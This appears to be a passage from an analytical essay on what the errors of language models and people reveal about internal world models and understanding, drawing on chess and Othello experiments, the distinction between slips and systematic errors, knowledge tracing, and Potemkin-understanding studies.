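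ChessBenchLLM shows the model the current position at every turn, as text and as a simple diagram, along with the moves so far. The model doesn't have to remember the game, so an illegal move can't be due simply to losing track of it. The model may have misread the position, misapplied a rule, or written the move down incorrectly.

Testing whether a model can remember the position requires hiding the board. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues tested 13 models in four modes of play. Three modes show the position and differ in how much reasoning they allow or require. The fourth, a blindfold mode, supplies only the moves, so the model has to work out the position itself. *ChessArena* ranks this mode as the hardest. *Tracking World States with Language Models* compared the legal moves in predicted and actual positions, and found that models had trouble tracking the state over long sequences.

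Prompts also affect how well a model follows the rules. In *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an older ChatGPT model given one special prompt played legally until move 20, but in ordinary conversation it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8. The opponents and openings also differed, so the prompt may not explain all of the gap. Still, the same model can seem to have an internal board or to lack one, depending on how someone sets up the game.

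### Marcus and Kreinin on illegal moves

Marcus contrasts language models with traditional chess software. Since Alan Turing's program of the late 1940s, such software has kept an explicit record of the board and updated it after every move. Nobody can point to such a record in a language model. Language models start making illegal moves in the middle of the game, once memorised openings run out, and Marcus takes this as evidence that they don't keep one. He cites the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got illegal moves from o3, a 2025 reasoning model, after as few as four moves.

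One of o3's errors was an illegal pawn capture that would have exposed its own king. A player who knows where every piece is can make this mistake by overlooking a line of attack. Trying to move a knight that isn't there, as in the game described earlier by yosefk (the programmer Yosef Kreinin), is better evidence that the player's record of the board is wrong.

Kreinin also argues on theoretical grounds that knowing where the pieces are would help a language model only marginally in predicting chess moves and commentary, so training does little to favor learning this. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's network are evidence against the general version of his claim, because both learned to track a board from prediction alone. But each was trained on only one game. Chess is a tiny part of a language model's training text, so an accurate board might improve its predictions too little to be worth the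 capacity. Kreinin allows that language models may learn a world model by accident, but argues that nobody can count on it.

In mid-2025, Marcus also conceded that the Othello work was a solid result, but he called it the only one he had seen and said he knew of nothing similar in more complicated games. Karvonen's chess network was already an example, though it was not a general language model.

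A 2026 post by jonathan, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, revived the argument with figures from another benchmark. The accompanying document, *ChessBench* (2026), which Claude wrote, reports at second hand that a Claude Opus model made legal moves 8% of the time on its own and 73% when given a list of the legal moves. The document presents this as confirmation that the model has no adequate internal model of the board.

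But a player can copy a move from a list without knowing the position, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have some other cause, such as a failure to follow instructions. The same cause may explain some of the failures without the list. The 8% also looks unusual, because every Claude Opus model in ChessBenchLLM's table played legally at least 85% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks run their games.

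### How often do people make illegal moves?

Marcus says that no experienced player would try to jump a queen over a knight, and the *ChessBench* document asserts that anyone who has learned the rules plays legally almost 100% of the time, but neither offers data. Even grandmasters make illegal moves, especially when short of time. At the 2017 World Blitz Championship, Ernesto Inarkiev left his king in check from Magnus Carlsen and gave check himself.

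Reliable rates of illegal moves by human players are hard to find. Online boards block illegal moves, and players at a physical board normally correct them before the game continues, so published games rarely contain any. A network trained on those games is in effect copying human play with the illegal moves already corrected.

Karvonen's network gets only a list of moves, so the right human comparison is a person who has the list but no board. Many people who never move a bishop through a pawn when they can see the board would soon do so without it, while a master who is used to blindfold play might not. There seem to be no published figures for how the rate of illegal moves changes with skill, but a small study could provide some. If a player made 1,500 blindfold moves (about 38 games) without an illegal one, we could be 95% confident that the player's rate was below the network's 0.2%.

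ChessBenchLLM's models have access to the position at every turn, so we should compare them with people looking at a board. Marcus is probably right here. A club player who tried an illegal move every 25 turns, as GPT-5.1 did without reasoning, would be very unusual. The comparison is much less clear for the best current models, which try an illegal move once in 200 to 500 moves.

### What behaviour and internal evidence support together

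An error rate alone can't show whether a network has a good internal board with occasional faults or only fragments of a board and many shortcuts, but probes and edits can help. For the Othello-GPT trained on random games, the internal evidence is consistent with the error rate. The network uses an internal board to choose moves, and that board is very accurate on random games, so its rare illegal moves are faults in a working model. The championship network, which has a 5% error rate, also has a real model of the board, but a much less complete one. The best probe made over five times as many errors on it, and in the detour tests described earlier, unusual moves soon led it into illegal play.

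General language models are harder to judge, because the evidence here comes almost entirely from their moves. Their rates of legal moves range from 48% to 99.8%, too widely for one verdict to cover them all. A model that makes illegal moves in half of its attempts can't be relied on to track a board, whatever it represents internally. If only one move in 500 is illegal, in positions the model can't have memorised, it must be using a lot of information about the position, though it may be getting most of it from the board it is shown. Marcus's claim that language models never form a proper model of the board is stronger than this evidence allows. Kreinin's warning that we can't count on them to have one is easier to defend, particularly for models that answer without reasoning.

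Some people have drawn much broader conclusions from the Othello experiments. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took Li and colleagues' result as support for the view that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that calling the board a world model doesn't close the gap between representing a board and understanding the world. The experiments establish that a network uses a representation of the board to play Othello. Someone could call that understanding, but it would be an understanding of Othello, not of the world in general.

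## What does the pattern of errors show that the rate does not?

Suppose two chess networks each name an illegal move once in 500 tries. The first network's illegal moves occur in all kinds of positions. The second network's occur only when it castles through an attacked square, which the rules forbid. The error rates are the same, but someone who studied the second network's mistakes could say what is wrong with its model and predict when it will next go wrong, which nobody could do for the first network.

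### Slips and systematic errors

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". She knows the past tense of "swim" but got it wrong this time. This is a *slip*, a wrong answer from a system that has the relevant knowledge. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin hasn't slipped, because he never learned the language.

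A small child who says "swimmed" is usually making a different kind of error from the adult. If she also says "runned" and "goed", she is following a rule, "add -ed", which works for most English verbs. Her mistake is a *systematic error*, meaning that it recurs in the same kind of case because of what she has learned or failed to learn. We can tell her "swimmed" from the adult's only by listening to what else they say.

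The linguist Pit Corder (1967), in *The significance of learner's errors*, made this distinction central to the study of language learning. He called systematic errors "errors" and slips "mistakes". An abstract titled *How Systematic and Random Are Errors and Mistakes in Texts* summarises his view that errors are evidence of the learner's underlying system, while mistakes come from things like tiredness. An error can even be better evidence than a correct answer. A child who says "goed" is probably using a rule, because her parents don't say it, whereas she may have copied "went" from them.

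Arithmetic provides clearer cases. Here are four answers from an imaginary pupil:

| Problem | Correct answer | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 |
| 81 − 36 | 45 | 55 |
| 70 − 24 | 46 | 54 |
| 78 − 25 | 53 | 53 |

The pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. This rule explains all three wrong answers and the right one, and it predicts that she will answer 44 instead of 36 to 94 − 58. If each problem had ten equally likely wrong answers, three random slips would match the rule's answers only once in 1,000 times. So her wrong answers are good evidence that she has a definite but incorrect model of subtraction.

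Her error rate depends almost entirely on the test, even though her method stays the same. If no column requires borrowing, she gets everything right. If the last digits are random, the top digit is smaller in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so she gets at least 45% of the problems wrong.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, described a computer system that looks for faulty procedures like this one, which they called *bugs*. They wanted it to identify a student's mistake and explain why the student made it. Brown and Van Lehn reported in 1980 that such programs had analysed the work of thousands of students and produced a large catalogue of precisely defined subtraction bugs. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* offered a simpler account that represents correct subtraction as a list of rules. Leaving out a rule, or adding one that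 belongs to another kind of arithmetic, reproduces most of the wrong strategies that children use. On more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, it accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that didn't come from misremembered number facts.

Many children's errors didn't fit any known bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that diagnostic programs failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have been careless or switched between methods, and others may have followed a rule that the programs didn't include. So failing to find a pattern in a system's errors doesn't show that there isn't one.

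### How much one wrong answer should change our minds

Teaching software often has to judge from a few answers whether a pupil knows a rule. One common method is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s. It uses a slip rate $s$, the chance that someone who knows the rule answers wrongly, and a guess rate $g$, the chance that someone who doesn't know it answers correctly. If $P$ is the probability that the pupil knew the rule before the question, then after a wrong answer it becomes

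$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P s}{P s + (1-P)(1-g)}.$$

Say we are 90% sure that a pupil knows the rule, with a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.2. One wrong answer lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.045}{0.125} = 0.36.$$

If the next answer is right, the probability rises again to

$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.95}{0.36 \times 0.95 + 0.64 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.342}{0.470} \approx 0.73.$$

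A wrong answer divides the odds that the pupil knows the rule by 16, because $0.8/0.05 = 16$, and a right answer multiplies them by 4.75, because $0.95/0.2 = 4.75$. Two right answers therefore more than make up for one wrong one. This calculation ignores the chance that the pupil learns the rule between questions, which the full method includes.

These results are very sensitive to the slip rate. The next table starts from the same 90% and shows the effect of a single error.

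| Slip rate | Probability of knowing the rule after one error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 30% | 77% |

People who treat one absurd mistake as proof that a system lacks some knowledge are assuming that the slip rate, meaning how often a system errs on things it knows, is close to zero. yosefk made this assumption when he argued that someone who knew the material would get it right if enough money were at stake. People who dismiss the same mistake are assuming a much higher rate. Neither side can estimate the rate from the mistake alone. They need to know how often the system fails on questions where other evidence, such as a reliable readout of its internal representation of the board, indicates that it has the knowledge.

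Knowledge tracing also assumes that a pupil either knows the rule or guesses. The pupil with the subtraction bug does neither, and the method would count her correct answers to easy problems as evidence that she can borrow.

### The same score from two different faults

Suppose a test has 100 items, five of them unusual. One system has the right model but makes random slips on 5% of items. Another relies on a shortcut that works for the 95 ordinary items and fails on the five unusual ones. Both score 95% on average, so we can't tell from the score alone which system we have. Similarly, the two sets of taxi routes in an earlier section had the same share of invalid routes but implied very different maps.

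Now look at where the errors fall. There are

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

ways to choose five items out of 100. If a system makes five errors and they are random slips, the chance that they fall on exactly the five unusual items is 1 in 75,287,520. A less perfect match is still strong evidence. The chance that at least four of the five errors fall on unusual items is about 1 in 158,000, and for at least three it is about 1 in 1,700.

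These odds apply only if we picked out the unusual items before seeing the results. Any five chess positions have something in common, and a researcher who looks for it afterwards will probably find it. If there were 1,000 plausible ways to define "unusual", each picking out a different set of five, the chance that random errors would match one of those sets exactly would be about 1 in 75,000. That chance is still small, but it would not stay small if we allowed looser matches and more definitions.

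A cluster of errors doesn't prove that the system lacks the right model either, because slips aren't always random. Firestone points out that English speakers easily follow "The dog who bit the cat barked" but get lost when a sentence has several clauses nested inside one another. Their errors cluster on one type of sentence, but he attributes them to limited working memory, not ignorance of grammar. To tell whether errors come from a limit like this or from a wrong model, we have to change the conditions and see whether the errors go away.

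### Ask again, and ask differently

The simplest way to tell a random slip from a faulty rule is to repeat the question. If a system slips at random 5% of the time, it will repeat only about one in 20 of its wrong answers with another wrong answer, whereas a system with a faulty rule should make the same error again. The test requires answers that can vary. A language model that always gives its most likely answer will repeat both kinds of error, so researchers have to sample its answers at random or change the question slightly.

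*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses repetition to study words that a document defines in its own way. One contract in its collection defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause says that a distributor must report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether this duty covers a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause, and correctly when it also saw the definition.

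In the main experiment, a smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered 761 multiple-choice questions about the vocabulary of an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group. Without the definitions, it got 229 wrong. It then answered each question ten more times. For 93 of the 229 errors, or 41%, it chose the same wrong answer all ten times. If every answer had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, ten wrong answers in a row would happen about six times in a million.

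DeepSeek got 44% of questions wrong when a common word had a new meaning, 25% when a word was invented, and 15% when a word had its ordinary meaning. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors, but in the same order (37%, 13% and 4%). The usual meaning of a common word therefore caused more errors than the unfamiliarity of an invented one.

Neither the model's stated confidence nor the agreement among its answers helped much in identifying wrong answers. On questions about redefined common words, a randomly chosen wrong answer had lower agreement than a randomly chosen right one 56% of the time and lower stated confidence 46% of the time, where chance is 50%.

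But a stable error can also come from missing information rather than a faulty world model. The best predictor of the bent coin always answers "heads", so it too repeats its errors, which come from facts it doesn't have. Many of Wu and Xiao's questions also leave out facts needed to answer them. Someone who reads one clause of a contract has little reason to suspect that "Trademarks" has a special meaning, and the test had no option to say so. When DeepSeek was given the source's definitions, its accuracy rose from 70% to 97%. When it wrote its own definitions first, its accuracy reached only 71%, because it fixed 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. So DeepSeek could usually apply the right meaning when given it, but had no way to work it out.

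In real contracts, the definitions fixed only about half of the errors. Some of the rest may have been correct answers marked wrong, since a language model wrote the answer key. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13.

Repeated errors can also show which part of a system is at fault. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studied models that read the elements of a screenshot. On new screens, 93.2% of one small model's misreadings were of elements it had misread before, although these made up only 36% of what it read. Its error rate was about 24 times as high on those elements as on the others. Some errors would recur even if they were independent, so such figures have to be compared with the rate expected by chance. A model from another family misread most of the elements, so many of its errors would have recurred by chance, and the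 excess over chance was much smaller.

Another test is to reword the question, and a harder one is to ask a different question that depends on the same fact. Wolfram and Schein's *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025) reports results from both. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, made the same mistakes regardless of the prompt's exact phrasing or language, but it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information.

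Suppose a model wrongly answers, in both English and French, that New York is further north than Rome. But if we ask for the latitudes, it correctly gives about 41 degrees for New York and 42 for Rome. The error appears in both languages, so it isn't a slip, and the correct latitudes mean we can't explain it by saying that the model has Rome in the wrong place. Wolfram and Schein suggest that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect a single, universal world model. That seems a fair reading, though a model with a single accurate store of information could produce the same results if it used that information unreliably for some questions.

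People are inconsistent in similar ways. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to people and language models, and found that changing one word could greatly raise or lower the accuracy of both. People's errors were broadly stable when they saw the problems again, so inattention and guessing can't fully explain them. If this kind of inconsistency shows that a language model has no world model, then the people in the experiment have none either.

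A system can also be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, like the pupil with the subtraction bug. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently language models apply a concept across related prompts. Among models with equal benchmark scores, the more consistent ones were more prone to mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict where it would make mistakes. Consistency is evidence that a system's answers come from a definite world model, but we still have to check whether that model is accurate.

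A third kind of test changes the surface of a problem but keeps its structure. In chess, we can swap the colours of all the pieces, flip the position from top to bottom so that every piece stays in its own column, and let the other side move. Every legal move in the old position has an exact counterpart in the new one. A system that applies the rules should do equally well on both, while one that relies on familiar sequences may not. We can also test many more rare cases. On a new test of 100 unusual items, the system with random slips should still score about 95%, and the one with the shortcut should score zero.

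### Easy questions and consistent answers

Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of easy questions from the first section, combines repeated questions with close variants. Kelly and colleagues organised its prompts into families of four, with each family testing one simple skill. One picture question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

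The five best models' fall from 96–98% on a single try to about 86% when they had to succeed consistently doesn't by itself show that their errors were systematic. If a model slips at random 3% of the time, the chance of four right answers in a row is

$$0.97^4 \approx 89\%.$$

Random slips could therefore explain a fall of about this size. They also scored perfectly when one success was enough, which suggests that they could do each of these tasks at least some of the time.

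The types of error are more informative. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. That share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. One plausible explanation is that the models lose some detail when they first process an image, and later reasoning cannot recover it. A model that miscounts the mugs for this reason can count well enough but has the wrong information about the scene. In the first section's terms, it is wrong about the present state but may be right about the rules.

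Each family of questions started from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the benchmark probably contains far more questions that models get wrong than a random collection of easy questions would. The 3% error rate therefore doesn't apply to easy questions in general.

We also can't easily guess from human performance where a model will fail. *MaRiO* (2026) tested people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 81 questions about scenes viewed from several positions. Gemini failed 19 of the 60 questions that every person answered correctly, and ten of the 21 that at least one person got wrong. If its errors were unrelated to human errors, we would expect it to fail seven or eight of those 21, so the overlap was only slightly greater than chance. Wu and Xiao found much more overlap between two language models. DeepSeek missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed,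 compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because it may well share the first model's wrong assumption.

### Three reasons a competent system may fail

Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes three things that can make a language model fail at a task it has the competence to do.

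**The test may require more than the knowledge it is meant to measure.** Suppose we want to find out whether a language model has learned that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" isn't. We can ask it which sentence is better, or compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tried both methods on six models of the time, with tasks about grammar and about which words plausibly complete a sentence. Comparing probabilities generally gave results at least as good as asking. To answer the question, a model has to report a judgement about the sentences as well as distinguish them. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether a model has learned the grammatical pattern.

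Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which people beat language models at getting verbs to agree with their subjects in heavily nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. (A sceptic could reply that the examples taught the models something, but a handful of sentences is unlikely to have taught them English grammar.)

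**The system may not have enough computation.** A student may fail to solve a problem mentally but succeed with pen and paper. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a language model that can process its internal activity repeatedly before it answers. In one test item, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars, and the model had to choose whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. After a few rounds of processing, it gave "jars" the higher probability. With more rounds, it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". What the model had learned stayed the same, so its first answer wasn't evidence that it couldn't solve the problem. Too little computation may also explain many of the illegal chess moves that language models make without written reasoning.

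**Another process may interfere.** Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then gradually developed a general method. It still did badly on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method. When the researchers kept only the general method's contribution, the predictions for new sums began to improve earlier in training. A habit that overrides the right rules could similarly explain the illegal rook move in the first section.

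### What would count against a claimed competence?

With this many possible excuses, a defender could explain away any failure. Psychologists face the same problem with infants and animals, and Firestone describes how they deal with it. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. So researchers put on puppet shows in which some objects appeared to float without support. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. This test didn't depend on hand control, and it revealed an expectation that the babies' ordinary behaviour had hidden.

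The same approach can also provide evidence that an animal lacks a competence. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone thinks this failure makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because their vocal tracts can't explain it.

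Anyone who claims that a system is competent despite its errors should name the obstacle that causes them and say how to remove it. If the errors persist without the obstacle, they count against the claim. But removing the obstacle must not supply the knowledge being tested. For example, legal play by a chess program that has been given a list of the legal moves isn't evidence that the program can work them out.

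A dispute over analogies illustrates this. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles about strings of letters. Other researchers shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had run the original study, replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that language models were bad at counting. If they were right, the models should do well when a tool did the counting, and continued failure would be evidence against their explanation. Webb and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, and it solved the new puzzles about as well as people did.

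We should also be able to predict from the obstacle where errors will occur. If limited computation is the cause, errors should become more common as problems require more steps. That doesn't fit the pupil with the subtraction bug, who makes errors even on two-digit problems, always in the same direction. A better conclusion is that she lacks the correct procedure, even if she is also tired.

Finally, the claim should include a slip rate. Suppose someone claims that a model knows a rule and, under good conditions, slips at most 5% of the time. If the model then gets four out of ten new questions wrong under those conditions, the claim is very hard to maintain, because independent slips at that rate would produce four or more errors in only about one in 1,000 such tests. The defender can raise the slip rate afterwards, but a claim that the model knows the rule and slips 40% of the time has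 little content.

### Correcting a wrong model

These calculations treat knowledge as fixed, but people and AI systems can discover that they are wrong and change their minds. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared how the two do this in 25 small video games from a test called ARC-AGI-3. The games have no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they played, and collected written reasoning from language models that had extra software for memory and planning.

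One study separated wrong beliefs about a game from plans that failed and from actions that didn't match the player's intention. In one game, a participant wrongly believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking on its end was enough. When a participant clicked just outside a button, the error was in the action, not in a belief about the rules.

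| | People (144 successful games) | Language models (119 successful games) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs about the rules, later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Failed plans, later recovered from | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |
| Unintended actions, later corrected | 134 of 136 | 6 of 7 |

People corrected 73% of their recorded false beliefs, and the models corrected 76% of theirs. The figure for people comes from only 15 cases, so their true rate could be between about 45% and 92%, too wide a range to show that either group is better at correcting false beliefs.

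The models had about five false beliefs per game, compared with one in every ten games for people. Liu and colleagues warn that this difference may partly reflect how the two groups express themselves. The models wrote notes and programs full of explicit claims that a researcher could check, whereas people didn't say everything they were thinking. People were also more likely to describe a rule vaguely, which makes errors harder to detect. For instance, they might say that an enemy follows the player without saying how far behind.

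The comparison also includes only games that the player or model eventually won. It leaves out any false belief that prevented someone from ever finishing, so the rates of correction among all players could be lower. Even the winners never visibly corrected some of their false beliefs, four among the people and 142 among the models.

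## Do mistakes show that a system does not understand?

Suppose two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP has a table of past measurements and gives the entry for the time in question. EQUATION uses a formula from Newtonian physics,

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres, $t$ is the time in seconds and $g$ is about 9.8. The formula ignores air resistance, so its answers for real objects are a little too large. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

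In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two scientists who accept these facts but disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, arguing that performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, and regards test scores as indirect evidence of what a system contains. On Dr Benchmark's view, a mistake is itself a shortfall in understanding, whereas on Dr Decode's it is only evidence of one, and that evidence can be misleading.

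### Two accounts of understanding

Dr Decode holds a *model-based* account, on which understanding consists of having the right internal properties, such as a world model. On this account, LOOK-UP does not understand because nothing in it connects the entry for two seconds with the entry for three. Such accounts have difficulty specifying which internal properties matter, and the right properties might also have no effect. Chen and colleagues point out that we might hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if she often misapplies it, even if researchers found the law encoded in her brain.

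On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists of what a system can do. It doesn't have to favour LOOK-UP, because an ability can extend beyond one test. LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, which isn't in its table, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Suppose the original test used only times from the table, and EQUATION does as well on new times as on those. If a fraction $u$ of the questions use new times, LOOK-UP's score falls to $0.83(1-u)$, which is below EQUATION's 76% once $u$ exceeds about 8%.

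A slightly better table could handle this change by averaging the distances for two and three seconds (about 19.6 and 44.1 metres). The result, 31.9 metres, is only 4% more than the formula's answer for 2.5 seconds. Predicting a fall on the Moon, where $g$ is about 1.62, is harder. Given only the new value of $g$, EQUATION can calculate that an object falls 7.3 metres in three seconds, but a table of measurements made on Earth doesn't contain the answer. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, thinks that seeing how things are connected means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

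Both accounts can favour EQUATION, though they treat its mistakes differently. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define understanding by ability, so mistakes matter directly. They define a subject by a set of questions, how often each comes up, and a rule that scores each answer from 0 ("ridiculous") to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of a ridiculous answer is negligible, for example below 0.001.

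Whether a program counts as understanding falling objects depends on the scoring rule, just as its error rate does. If the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both of our programs reach the passing grade, but neither counts as understanding because too many of their answers are ridiculous (17% for LOOK-UP and 24% for EQUATION). If the rule gives 0.9 for a near miss, EQUATION may count as understanding.

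Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow rare lapses because we allow them in people. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, a system's rate of such answers must be at most

$$1 - 0.95^{1/100} \approx 0.05\%,$$

or about one in 2,000. Confirming such a low rate takes thousands of questions, so they propose to ask for explanations as well. A good explanation implies that the system could also answer many similar questions. This shortcut assumes that a system that can explain something can also apply it.

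(Some philosophers also require the right kind of contact with the subject, or conscious experience of it. Mistakes are poor evidence about either.)

### Mistakes that explain away success

Some mistakes are strong evidence against understanding because they suggest that earlier right answers came from something other than understanding. One example in Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's 2023 survey of the debate about understanding in language models is a test that gives a reason and a conclusion, and asks which of two assumptions connects them. BERT, a 2018 language model, scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then found that words such as "not" pointed to the right answer in many of the questions. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about chance. Its new mistakes are good evidence that it hadn't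 followed the arguments in the original test either.

Errors also cast doubt on a system's understanding when they depend on something that shouldn't matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple code. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding rule was the same. People also guess at likely words, but someone who had mastered the rule could decode an unlikely sentence letter by letter. Models that reason before they answer do much better, but the likelihood of the message still affects their accuracy.

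### Defining a concept without being able to use it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests designed for people may not work for language models. A teacher can tell from a few questions whether a pupil understands haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will give a wrong definition and write incorrect haiku. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a pupil can also recognise and write haiku.

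To make this precise, take all the possible definitions and examples of a concept. Let $f(x) = 1$ if someone accepts item $x$ as correct and $f(x) = 0$ if not, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of items $S$ that people get entirely right only if they have the correct interpretation. A system has *Potemkin understanding* if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad\text{but}\quad f \neq f^*.$$

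The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with no real houses behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use it. The models were wrong about 28% of the time when they judged whether something was an example of the concept, where guessing would give 50%. (The published rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that 1 means guessing.) They also failed 40% of the time when writing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then identified the word as not rhyming.

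The researchers also tested whether the models had consistent but wrong ideas of the concepts. Each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so about 1.5% of the time. So part of GPT-4o's problem was inconsistency. The pupil with the subtraction bug in the previous section, by contrast, applied one wrong rule consistently.

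A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human baseline. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often, and accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly. The post halves all three error rates, although the researchers had doubled only the first. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples of errors that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make, but without data from people we can't tell how unusual the pattern is.

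People can define things they can't apply. The physicist Richard Feynman described students in Brazil who could recite how reflection polarises light but didn't realise that the light reflected from the bay outside was an example. He concluded that they had memorised the words without understanding them. His story counts against the claim that no human shows this pattern, but it supports treating the pattern as evidence against understanding.

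Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automated test on a wider range of subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. About 31% of the grades differed from what a consistent model would have given. This is weaker evidence of Potemkin understanding, since the new questions can be harder than the original. In the paper's example, Claude correctly said what second cousins are. It then concluded that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. That is right, but Claude didn't accept it when grading. Many people who know what a second cousin is would hesitate over that question too.

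### Do newer models still have the problem?

The models in that study are now old. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tried a similar approach on five newer ones. They used 400 puzzles from a well-known test called ARC-AGI-1, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The models also had to use each rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries it out
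- judge whether five further pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. They passed all five further tests for 47%, 58% and 38% of the puzzles respectively. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model with an independent 88% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 53% of the time.

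Beger and colleagues tested whether varied tasks expose more failures than repeated attempts at one task by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for five attempts at a single task. Without the task of inventing a pair, the rates were almost equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. These failures look mostly like slips, although choosing puzzles the model had already passed would have excluded many of its more stable gaps.

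Beger and colleagues also report that models often give answers that contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right and another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so selecting these cases nearly guarantees low agreement. The result does show that the models gave wrong answers that their own programs could have caught.

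On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. But they produced a correct program just 6% to 25% of the time, so most of these failures don't fit the Potemkin pattern. Nobody gave the five tests to a group of ordinary people, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort.

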